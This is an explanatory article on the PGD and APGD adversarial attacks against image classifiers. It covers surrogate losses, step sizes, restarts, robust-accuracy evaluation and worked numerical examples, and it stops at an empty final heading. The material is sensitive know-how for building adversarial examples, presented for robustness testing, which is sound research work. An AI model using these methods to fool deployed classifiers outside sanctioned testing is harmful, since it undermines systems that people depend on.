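# PGD and APGD: does a higher attained loss mean a stronger adversarial attack?

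## What is an attack on a classifier trying to maximise?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD (APGD) are algorithms for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets them wrong. Researchers use them mostly to test defences. They train a network to withstand such alterations, then attack it and count how many test inputs it still gets right. The count means little if the attack is weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described PGD as the most popular method for such tests and proposed APGD, a version that adjusts its own step size as it runs. They also included APGD in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become a standard test.

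An attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer. PGD and APGD both search for a small change to the input that increases a number called the loss, which is only a proxy for that goal. The one that reaches a higher loss on the same network is therefore not necessarily the stronger attack.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of the work on PGD and APGD concerns image classifiers. To such a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a much-used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so 3,072 numbers each. A network with K classes turns these into K raw scores, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

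p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, so converting logits to probabilities never changes the predicted class. PGD and APGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how a tiny change in any input number affects the outputs.

If attackers could change the image without limit, the task would be trivial, because they could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The size of the change is therefore capped by a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon). The most common measure of size is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, and pixel intensities stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the attacker may move all 3,072 values up or down by as much as 8 steps at once. The main alternative is the l2 norm, the Euclidean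 length of the whole change, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set the limits at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These remain the usual settings. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not interchangeable, since moving all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a change of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

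The feasible set S of an image x contains every valid image within the limit:

S = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every entry of x′ lies between 0 and 1 }

If y is the correct class of x, an adversarial example is any x′ in S that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this definition assumes changes this small don't change the true class, so a changed answer is a mistake. They concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but argue that a model that fails even under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

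### From a wrong answer to a loss

An attacker tries to maximise the misclassification indicator, or 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the classifier gets x′ wrong and 0 if it gets x′ right. The attacker wants a point in S where this loss equals 1.

An attack cannot try every point. Even with whole-number pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options for each of its 3,072 numbers, or roughly 10^3780 candidates. The practical alternative is to follow the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the function responds to a small change in each input number. This fails for the indicator because its slope is exactly zero wherever a single class leads. The logits vary continuously with the input, so if the correct class leads at x′, it still leads after a small enough nudge in any direction, and the indicator stays at 0. The indicator is just as flat where a wrong class leads. It jumps only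 where two classes tie for first place, and it has no slope at a jump. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes the discontinuous error as incompatible with first-order optimisation, the family of methods that work from gradients.

Attackers get round this with a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that they maximise in place of the indicator. Two are in common use. Cross-entropy (CE) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and the margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit:

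CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Margin = (largest z_i with i ≠ y) − z_y

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (2, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the correct class has probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.665 = 0.41, and the margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The table adds two altered versions of the same input, with logits invented for illustration.

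| Logits (correct class first) | 0-1 loss | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.665 | 0.41 | −1.0 |
| (1.9, 1.1, 0) | 0 | 0.625 | 0.47 | −0.8 |
| (1.2, 1.5, 0.1) | 1 | 0.373 | 0.99 | +0.3 |

From the first row to the second, the 0-1 loss does not change but both surrogates increase. A gradient method can follow that increase.

The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. So, as Croce and Hein point out, if an adversarial example exists, the highest margin loss in the feasible set is positive. With three or more classes, no cross-entropy threshold separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

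The margin loss is also called the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared seven objectives and found that cross-entropy, until then the one most often suggested in the literature, performed worst. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well on most models. The tasks differed, since Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that fools the network, while Gowal and colleagues looked for any such change within a fixed limit.

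### The inner maximisation

The idea of an attack as a maximisation problem owes much of its currency to a paper about defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the training of a robust network as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss, and E for the average over images and their correct classes. The inner maximisation searches each image's feasible set for the point with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking the current network and then training it on the results.

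During evaluation the weights are fixed, so only the inner problem remains, to be solved separately for each test image. This is why the same algorithm can be used both to train a defence and to test it.

The loss of a deep network is not concave in its input. It can have many separate peaks, and a method that climbs from its starting point may stop on a low one. An attack's attained loss is the highest value it found, which is at most the true maximum. Notation often hides the difference between the two. For instance, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses one symbol for both the true maximum and the value the attack reached, and notes explicitly that the attack is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

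*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the worst-case loss from the loss an attack attains. Loss on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so it may be too high or too low. Loss under attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

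### Robust accuracy and the stronger attack

Evaluators usually report accuracy rather than loss. The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs that it gets right at every point of their feasible sets. An input that the model gets wrong without an attack counts as a failure, since the original image belongs to its own feasible set. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. Evaluators therefore report robust accuracy under a particular attack, which is the share of inputs that the model gets right both before and after that attack.

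Reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered image, but a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example elsewhere in the feasible set. If one exists, the evaluation wrongly counts the input as robust.

The size of the error can be measured for some small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated a network into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and had a solver either produce an adversarial example or prove that none exists. They did this for every test image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the results with PGD's. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracies for one small architecture, trained separately for each limit.

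| l-infinity limit | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD overestimated the classifier's robust accuracy only slightly at the smallest perturbation limit, but by almost ten percentage points at the largest. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the feasible set. A longer or better-tuned PGD run might have reduced the overestimate.

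Evaluations of defended networks have overestimated robust accuracy by much more. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, had 75% robust accuracy in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10% when they re-examined it. The robust accuracy of an ImageNet defence fell from 75% to zero. Results for the best current models are also only upper bounds. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%.

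An attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so two attacks can be ranked without knowing the true value. When both are run on the same model and test inputs, under the same perturbation limit, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value and is the stronger attack. Croce and Hein use "stronger" in this sense, and Gowal and colleagues use it similarly, for an attack that finds adversarial examples more often. The ranking holds only for that model, since Carlini and colleagues caution that no attack is strongest on every model. The stronger attack may also miss some inputs that the weaker one breaks, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

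Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which depends on which images are counted. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then 45%. The success rate is 50% if it means the share of the 900 originally correct images that the attack made wrong, and 55% if it means the share of all 1,000 images that end up wrong.

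The word "budget" is also ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues use "perturbation budget" for ε, while Croce and Hein use "budget" for the number of gradient steps. Raising ε enlarges the feasible set, which makes the attacker's problem easier, so the true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Allowing more steps can only improve the search, and changes neither the feasible set nor the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues include ε in the threat model, the stated conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold, but leave out the step count. They argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

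The earliest attack in this line used a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the loss around x by a straight-line function. Under an l-infinity limit such a function rises most when every input number moves the full distance ε in the direction of its own slope, which gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

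where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With ε = 0.25 this one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a much smaller size, clipping the image back into the feasible set after each one. Mądry and colleagues ran essentially the same iteration from random starting points within the limit, under the name it has kept, projected gradient descent.

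## How does projected gradient descent raise the loss?

PGD takes many small uphill steps on the loss and returns to the feasible set whenever a step leaves it. It has "descent" in its name because optimisation methods usually minimise, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss. One run goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting point, either the original image x or a random point in the feasible set S.
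2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of fixed size α in an uphill direction d, worked out from g.
4. If the new point lies outside S, replace it with the nearest point in S. This is the projection, P.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the iteration budget runs out.

In one line, with t counting the iterations:

x^(t+1) = P( x^(t) + α · d^(t) )

Each iteration needs one forward pass through the network for the loss and one backward pass for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of 2/255 and used 20 such steps for their hardest test. Seven steps can move a pixel value by up to 14/255, so a run that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the feasible set with steps left to change direction.

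### Which way is up?

The steepest direction depends on how one measures the length of a step. For a small step d, the loss changes by approximately

g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + … + g_n d_n

PGD takes the step of size at most α that makes this sum largest, measuring size in the same norm as the perturbation limit.

In the l-infinity norm, each entry of d can take any value between −α and α, independently of the others. As in FGSM, the sum is therefore largest when each entry has size α and the same sign as the matching entry of g, so the best step is α · sign(g).

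In the l2 norm, the squares of d's entries must add up to at most α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed α times the l2 length of g, and it reaches that value only if d points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore α · g / ‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length α.

For a two-pixel image with gradient (0.4, −0.3) and α = 0.1, the l-infinity step is (0.1, −0.1), with a predicted gain in loss of 0.07. The l2 step is (0.08, −0.06), with a predicted gain of 0.05. If the second gradient component were −0.003, the l-infinity step would still change the second pixel by 0.1, but the l2 step would change it by less than 0.001.

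Neither step depends on the length of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because this makes the step size simpler to choose.

### Clipping, and whether the sign is necessary

The projection returns the point of S with the smallest Euclidean distance to the point PGD has just reached. Squared distance is a sum over pixel values, and an l-infinity limit confines each value to its own interval, so each can be handled separately. The nearest point in an interval is the value itself if it lies inside, and otherwise the closer endpoint. Projection is then just clipping, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out:

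new x_i = the stepped value, cut off below at max(0, x_i − ε) and above at min(1, x_i + ε)

where x_i on the right is the original pixel value. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and steps to 0.54 comes back to 0.53. Under an l2 limit, leaving aside the range from 0 to 1, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε and keeps its direction.

The sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so a pixel with a steep slope moves as far as one with a nearly flat slope. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters under an l-infinity limit. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for seven steps with a limit of 8/255, using the sign, the raw gradient times a constant, or their own method, raw gradient descent (RGD), and tuned the step size for each.

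| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixel values at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (standard PGD) | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

PGD with the raw gradient led sign PGD in the early steps, even though sign PGD had the stronger start. Sign PGD began at a random point, while raw-gradient PGD and RGD began at the original image. After seven steps, raw-gradient PGD was the weakest of the three attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to many pixels with small slopes barely moving, and to clipping, which discarded much of the extra information in the larger slopes. Suppose a large slope pushes a pixel's change to 3ε. Clipping cuts the change to ε, and a small slope in the opposite direction then moves it back inside the limit. RGD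 keeps the unclipped total and clips only the copy that goes into the network. The same small slope might reduce the total from 3ε to 2.8ε, so the clipped change would stay at ε.

Across 19 combinations of network and perturbation limit, the raw gradient produced a weaker attack than the sign in 15 and a stronger one in four. RGD matched or beat the sign in all 19, but by at most 1.15 percentage points, and its advantage shrank when the attacks had more steps. The sign is therefore not necessary, but an evaluator who runs PGD for many steps probably loses little by using it.

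Yang and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that the sign works because larger changes to the input bring larger gains in loss. This argument is less convincing because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gain, which can't guarantee that a larger change raises the loss more. The theorem also assumes a network with one hidden layer.

### How a fixed step gets stuck

PGD can miss the maximum even on a function with a single peak. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function f(x) = 1 − (x − 0.3)² has its maximum of 1 at x = 0.3. If PGD starts at x = 0 and takes sign steps of size 0.5, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 and never reaches the maximum.

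| Iteration | x | f(x) | Slope | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.91 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.91 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The gradient always points towards the peak, but every step overshoots it. The iterates alternate between 0 and 0.5 forever, and f never exceeds 0.96. Projection has no effect, because no step leaves the interval. Once a run returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same steps, because the gradient there is the same. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this to save computation by detecting such cycles and stopping the run.

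An ordinary gradient step would shrink near the peak because the slope does. With a multiplier of 0.25, x would go from 0 to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625, halving the distance to the peak each time. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, show that a sign step equals a gradient step with multiplier α/|g_i|, which grows as the slope flattens. In the example, the multiplier is 0.83 at x = 0 and rises to 1.25 at x = 0.5, where x is closer to the peak. Standard convergence proofs need steps that shrink, so they don't cover this method.

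Croce and Hein identify three weaknesses in standard PGD, and the example has all of them. One is the fixed step size, whose value strongly affects the result. In the example, a step of 0.2 raises f to 0.99, while a step of 0.5 raises it only to 0.96. *Witchcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) also reports that iterative attacks are highly sensitive to step size, and proposes drawing it at random.

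PGD also doesn't adapt to its iteration budget. With a given step size, its first ten steps are the same whether it has ten steps or a thousand. A step of 0.01 would eventually reach the peak, but after ten iterations it would only have reached x = 0.1, where f is again 0.96. With a thousand iterations, it would make sense to start with large steps and finish with small ones.

Finally, PGD doesn't adjust to the trend of the loss. In the example, the best value stops improving after one step, but PGD continues unchanged. Croce and Hein also saw the loss level off after a few iterations on real networks, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. APGD responds to all three problems by reducing its step size during the run.

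The loss can stop rising because the step size is too large, even when a higher loss is reachable. In the example, a thousand more steps of 0.5 would not improve on 0.96, but a smaller step would. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/4, found that the loss levelled off before the end, and took this as a sign that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence. That may be right for its networks, but the plateau alone can't establish it.

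Because of the cycle, the result also depends on which point the attack returns. Basic PGD returns the last one, which is x = 0.5 with f = 0.96 after an odd number of steps and x = 0 with f = 0.91 after an even number, so an extra step can lower the final loss. Returning the best point found avoids this with almost no extra computation, since the attack computes the loss at each step anyway. Basic PGD can also find a misclassified point and then move away from it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) calls it a "silent success" when a run passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that the network classifies correctly. An evaluator who checks only the last point counts that image as robust.

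### Many peaks and many restarts

With a concave function like the one above, any peak is the highest peak, so a well-chosen sequence of shrinking steps will find it. For the non-concave loss of a neural network this no longer holds. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and rises for positive z. Two such units are enough to make two peaks. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function

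h(x) = max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, −x)

rises from 0 in both directions, to 1 at the right end and 2 at the left. A run that starts at 0.1 with small steps climbs to the right end and stays there. No change to the step count will help it, because every slope it meets points away from the better peak.

A restart might help, since half of all random starting points lie on the left. In general, if a share p of starting points leads to an adversarial example, r independent restarts find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. With p = 0.001, a thousand restarts succeed 63% of the time, and ten thousand almost always succeed. If p is one in a billion, ten thousand restarts will almost certainly fail, and the evaluator will see the same result as if no adversarial example existed.

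Mądry and colleagues tested how restarts behave on real networks, in an experiment that did much to establish trust in PGD. They took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets and attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each example, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the l-infinity ball around the image, ran it until the loss levelled off, and plotted the final cross-entropy values. On each network, the values for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

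The runs had found many separate peaks of similar height, since their final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one to another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other such attacks. They acknowledged that much higher isolated peaks might exist, but argued that gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them.

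This was good evidence for the networks they tested, but it came from only five examples, and restarts can still help when they reach similar losses. On the paper's own adversarially trained MNIST network, going from one 40-step run to 20 restarts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. A small difference in loss may be enough to change the network's prediction for an image near the decision boundary.

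The pattern also fails on some other networks. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that regularise the logits during training and add little computation. They ran PGD on MNIST with ε = 0.3, first with common default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with 10,000 restarts. The table gives the robust accuracy after each attack.

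| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.196 | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing appeared fairly robust under the default attack, but almost all of that apparent robustness was due to the attack's weak search. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses over 10,000 restarts for single images under clean logit pairing. For some images, only a few starting points led to a high loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found tightly clustered final losses. Adversarial training was much more robust, although the restarts still reduced its robustness by another 4.7 points.

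Opinions differ on how much restarts help. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per input raised PGD's success rate on all four of its datasets, whereas *Stop Walking in Circles!* describes the gains as marginal. Both can be true, since the gain depends on the network and on how well a single run already does. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) note in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that restarts can add little when different starting images produce nearly identical outputs, because the runs then end in much the same place.

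## How does APGD adapt its step size?

PGD can keep stepping over a peak in the loss because its step size is fixed. APGD computes gradient steps and projections in the same way, but at scheduled points it checks how the loss has been changing and halves the step size if progress has been poor. The user chooses only the number of iterations, since Croce and Hein fixed every other constant and used the same values for all networks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the same starting step, checkpoints and halvings.

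### The algorithm line by line

Let f be the surrogate loss for one image, N the iteration budget and η the step size. The algorithm in Croce and Hein runs as follows:

1. Start at a point x^(0) in the feasible set with η = 2ε, and take one ordinary PGD step to reach x^(1).
2. Store the higher of the two losses as f_max, and the point where it occurred as x_max.
3. From the current point x^(k), take a PGD step of size η and project it, which gives a provisional point z^(k+1).
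4. Combine the move towards z^(k+1) with part of the previous move, and project again to get x^(k+1).
5. If the loss at x^(k+1) exceeds f_max, update f_max and x_max.
6. If k is a checkpoint and one of two halving conditions holds, halve η and replace x^(k+1) with x_max.
7. Repeat from line 3 until the budget runs out, then return x_max and f_max.

In symbols, lines 3 and 4 are

z^(k+1) = P( x^(k) + η · d^(k) )

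x^(k+1) = P( x^(k) + α · (z^(k+1) − x^(k)) + (1 − α) · (x^(k) − x^(k−1)) )

Here P is the projection and d is the uphill direction, as in PGD, but α is now the momentum coefficient instead of the step size. Croce and Hein set α to 0.75, so each update combines three quarters of the new move with a quarter of the last one.

APGD's starting step of 2ε is the largest useful step under an l-infinity limit. Each pixel value can vary within an interval at most 2ε wide, so a step of 2ε, after clipping, moves it from anywhere in the interval to one of the ends. A larger step would give the same result.

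Such large steps can throw a pixel back and forth, and the momentum term dampens this. Take ε = 8/255 and measure the change to one pixel value in units of 1/255, so that it can range from −8 to 8. The run starts at 0, the slope is positive, and the first step takes the change to 8. If the slope then turns negative, plain PGD with the same step size would send it to −8. APGD sends it to

8 + 0.75 × (−8 − 8) + 0.25 × (8 − 0) = −2

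If the slope had stayed positive, the same formula would have given 10, and the second projection would have reduced that to 8. Croce and Hein added the momentum to keep some influence from earlier steps while the step size is large. The algorithm doesn't reset the momentum when it returns to x_max, so the next update also includes a quarter of the jump back.

### When APGD halves the step

The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the budget, rounded up to whole iterations:

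w_j = ⌈(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_j) · N⌉

Croce and Hein's recurrence is equivalent to s_1 = 0.22 and s_(j+1) = max(s_j − 0.03, 0.06), where s_j is the share of the iteration budget between one checkpoint and the next. The first period is 22% of the budget, and each later period is shorter by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps, so the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

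At a checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint brought no halving, and f_max has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, the threshold in the rise-count condition is 0.75 × 22 = 16.5, so APGD halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the 22 updates raised the loss. The table gives this count for each checkpoint, and the step size for ε = 8/255 in a run that starts at 16/255 and halves the step size at every checkpoint.

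| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Rises needed to avoid a halving by the count | Step size after halving every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625/255 |

Within a run, the step size can stay the same or shrink, but it never grows. It depends on each image's own loss history, so two images in the same batch can end with very different step sizes.

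The no-improvement condition covers runs that pass the rise count without improving on the best loss so far. Suppose the loss goes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, then drops to 1.0 and repeats. Four in five updates raise the loss, which is above the 75% threshold, but the best value stays at 1.4. Croce and Hein added this condition to break such cycles. It applies only if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, which gives a newly halved step at least one full period between checkpoints to find an improvement. The rise count does not have this restriction and can halve the step at every checkpoint.

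Croce and Hein explain the idea as keeping the step size while the loss grows fast enough. But APGD counts the updates that raise the loss, regardless of how much they raise it, so an increase of 0.0001 counts as much as an increase of 1. A run whose loss rises slightly at every update will keep its step size even if a different one would make much faster progress.

### The single-peaked example again

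On f(x) = 1 − (x − 0.3)², PGD with a step of 0.5 alternated between 0 and 0.5 forever. Half of its steps raised the loss, well below 75%, so APGD would halve the step at the first checkpoint. A step of 0.25 from the best point so far, x = 0.5, leads to x = 0.25, where f = 0.9975. The table shows the run through two more halvings, leaving out momentum to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step size | Starting point | Points visited | Best f so far |
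|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.9975 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.9975 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.3125 | 0.9998 |

The step of 0.125 does not raise the loss, because it lands at 0.375, which is further from the peak than 0.25. APGD then returns to 0.25 and halves the step size again, so the next step reaches 0.3125. Further halvings bring the loss closer to 1.

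The real algorithm would start with a step of 2 here, because the interval from −1 to 1 corresponds to ε = 1. From x = 0 it would jump between the two ends of the interval without improving on its starting point, and it would reach the first row's step of 0.5 only after two halvings. Momentum would also change the path. With a step of 0.5, the run would go from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and 0.5625, so it would find the value 0.9975 before any halving.

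### Exploration and exploitation

Croce and Hein describe a run as a gradual shift from exploration to exploitation. Large steps let the attack cross the feasible set and try distant regions, while small steps only let it increase the loss near its current point. The attack therefore returns to x_max when it halves the step size, so that the local search starts from the best point found so far. The early periods are longer to allow more exploration before the steps shrink. Small steps raise the loss more often but by less, and Croce and Hein took the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD as evidence that searching the whole feasible set is worthwhile.

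The budget determines how long each stage lasts. With 25 iterations the first checkpoint comes after 6 updates, and with 1,000 it comes after 220. By iteration 100, a run with a budget of 100 has finished, whereas a run with a budget of 1,000 is still using a step size of 2ε. In Croce and Hein's plots for robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, runs with larger budgets raised the cross-entropy more slowly but ended higher. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step APGD run therefore can't replace a 100-step run, although with fixed-step PGD the two would be identical. Because the checkpoints are fractions of the budget, there are eight of them whether the budget is 100 or 1,000 iterations. A larger budget therefore adds iterations at each step size but doesn't make the final step smaller.

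How much APGD actually explores is less clear. Under an l-infinity limit, a pixel at its limit stays there as long as its gradient points outwards, however large the step. If few gradients change sign, the attack hardly moves even with a large step size.

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues found signs of this in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), uses APGD's starting step, checkpoints and halving conditions, but its search direction combines the current gradient with earlier directions. Using the margin loss on CIFAR-10 networks, they tracked which wrong class had the highest logit as each attack ran. That class changed at least once for 42.47% of the images under ACG, but for only 1.36% under APGD. Projection also undid more of APGD's movement than of ACG's, and APGD's success rate levelled off early in the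 run.

They then switched direction partway through the run on a CIFAR-10 network where the two attacks differed a lot. The success rate here is the share of all attacked images that the network ends up misclassifying.

| Direction while the step was 2ε | Direction after the first halving | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| APGD's | APGD's | 49.67% |
| APGD's | Conjugate gradient | 50.85% |
| Conjugate gradient | APGD's | 55.77% |
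| Conjugate gradient | Conjugate gradient | 55.77% |

On this network, all of ACG's advantage came from the stage before the first halving. That supports Croce and Hein's view that early exploration matters, but it also suggests that APGD's large steps explore less than the description implies. This network had the widest gap of the 64 that Yamamura and colleagues tested, and on most of the others ACG led by less than one percentage point.

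The exact timing of the checkpoints seems to matter less. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) ran an automated search over the three constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 for an improved version of ACG. The search led them to 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08, which nearly doubles the first period and puts the checkpoints of a 100-step run at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. This changed robust accuracy by at most 0.21 points on the five CIFAR-10 networks in the search. APGD might respond differently because it searches in another direction, but the exact values of the published constants probably don't matter much.

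### The loss as a control signal

Fixed-step PGD needs only the gradient of the loss to choose its next point. APGD also uses the loss values to decide when to halve the step and where to resume. It doesn't check the predicted class for either decision.

APGD's rules for halving the step size depend only on the order of the loss values, not their size. Suppose the cross-entropy, −log p_y, were replaced with minus the probability of the correct class, −p_y. Each loss rises exactly when the other does, and their gradients point in the same direction, since the gradient of −p_y is p_y times that of the cross-entropy. APGD discards the length of the gradient, so apart from rounding errors it would visit the same points, halve the step size at the same checkpoints and fool the network on the same images. The attained loss would be very different, because −p_y can never exceed 0 whereas cross-entropy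 has no upper limit.

APGD uses the loss to rank the points it visits, and a poor ranking can misdirect the search. Suppose a run passes close to the decision boundary, where one wrong class scores almost as high as the correct one. Later it reaches a point with a higher cross-entropy because the probability has spread over many wrong classes, none of which scores close to the correct one. When APGD next halves the step size, it returns to the later point and searches around it with smaller steps. With the margin loss, it would have returned to the point near the boundary.

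A misleading loss can also make APGD halve its step size when a larger step would work better. If the loss is very jagged, few updates will raise it, so APGD will halve its step after the first period, which may weaken the attack. Croce and Hein found that fixed-step PGD beat APGD mainly on defences where a constant step of 2ε worked best, and suggested that PGD with such large steps acts as an informed random search. Once APGD has halved its step, it returns to 2ε only when it restarts.

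*Indicators of Attack Failure* tested APGD with two losses against Deep Neural Rejection, a defence that adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. On 100 test images, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the DLR loss, which divides the margin by a gap between ranked logits. The defence gave many inputs nearly equal scores for all classes, so the divisor became tiny and the DLR loss saturated. The experiment can't show how much of the gap in accuracy came from poor gradient directions and how much from poor halvings and returns, since both depend on the same loss.

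### Which image does the code return?

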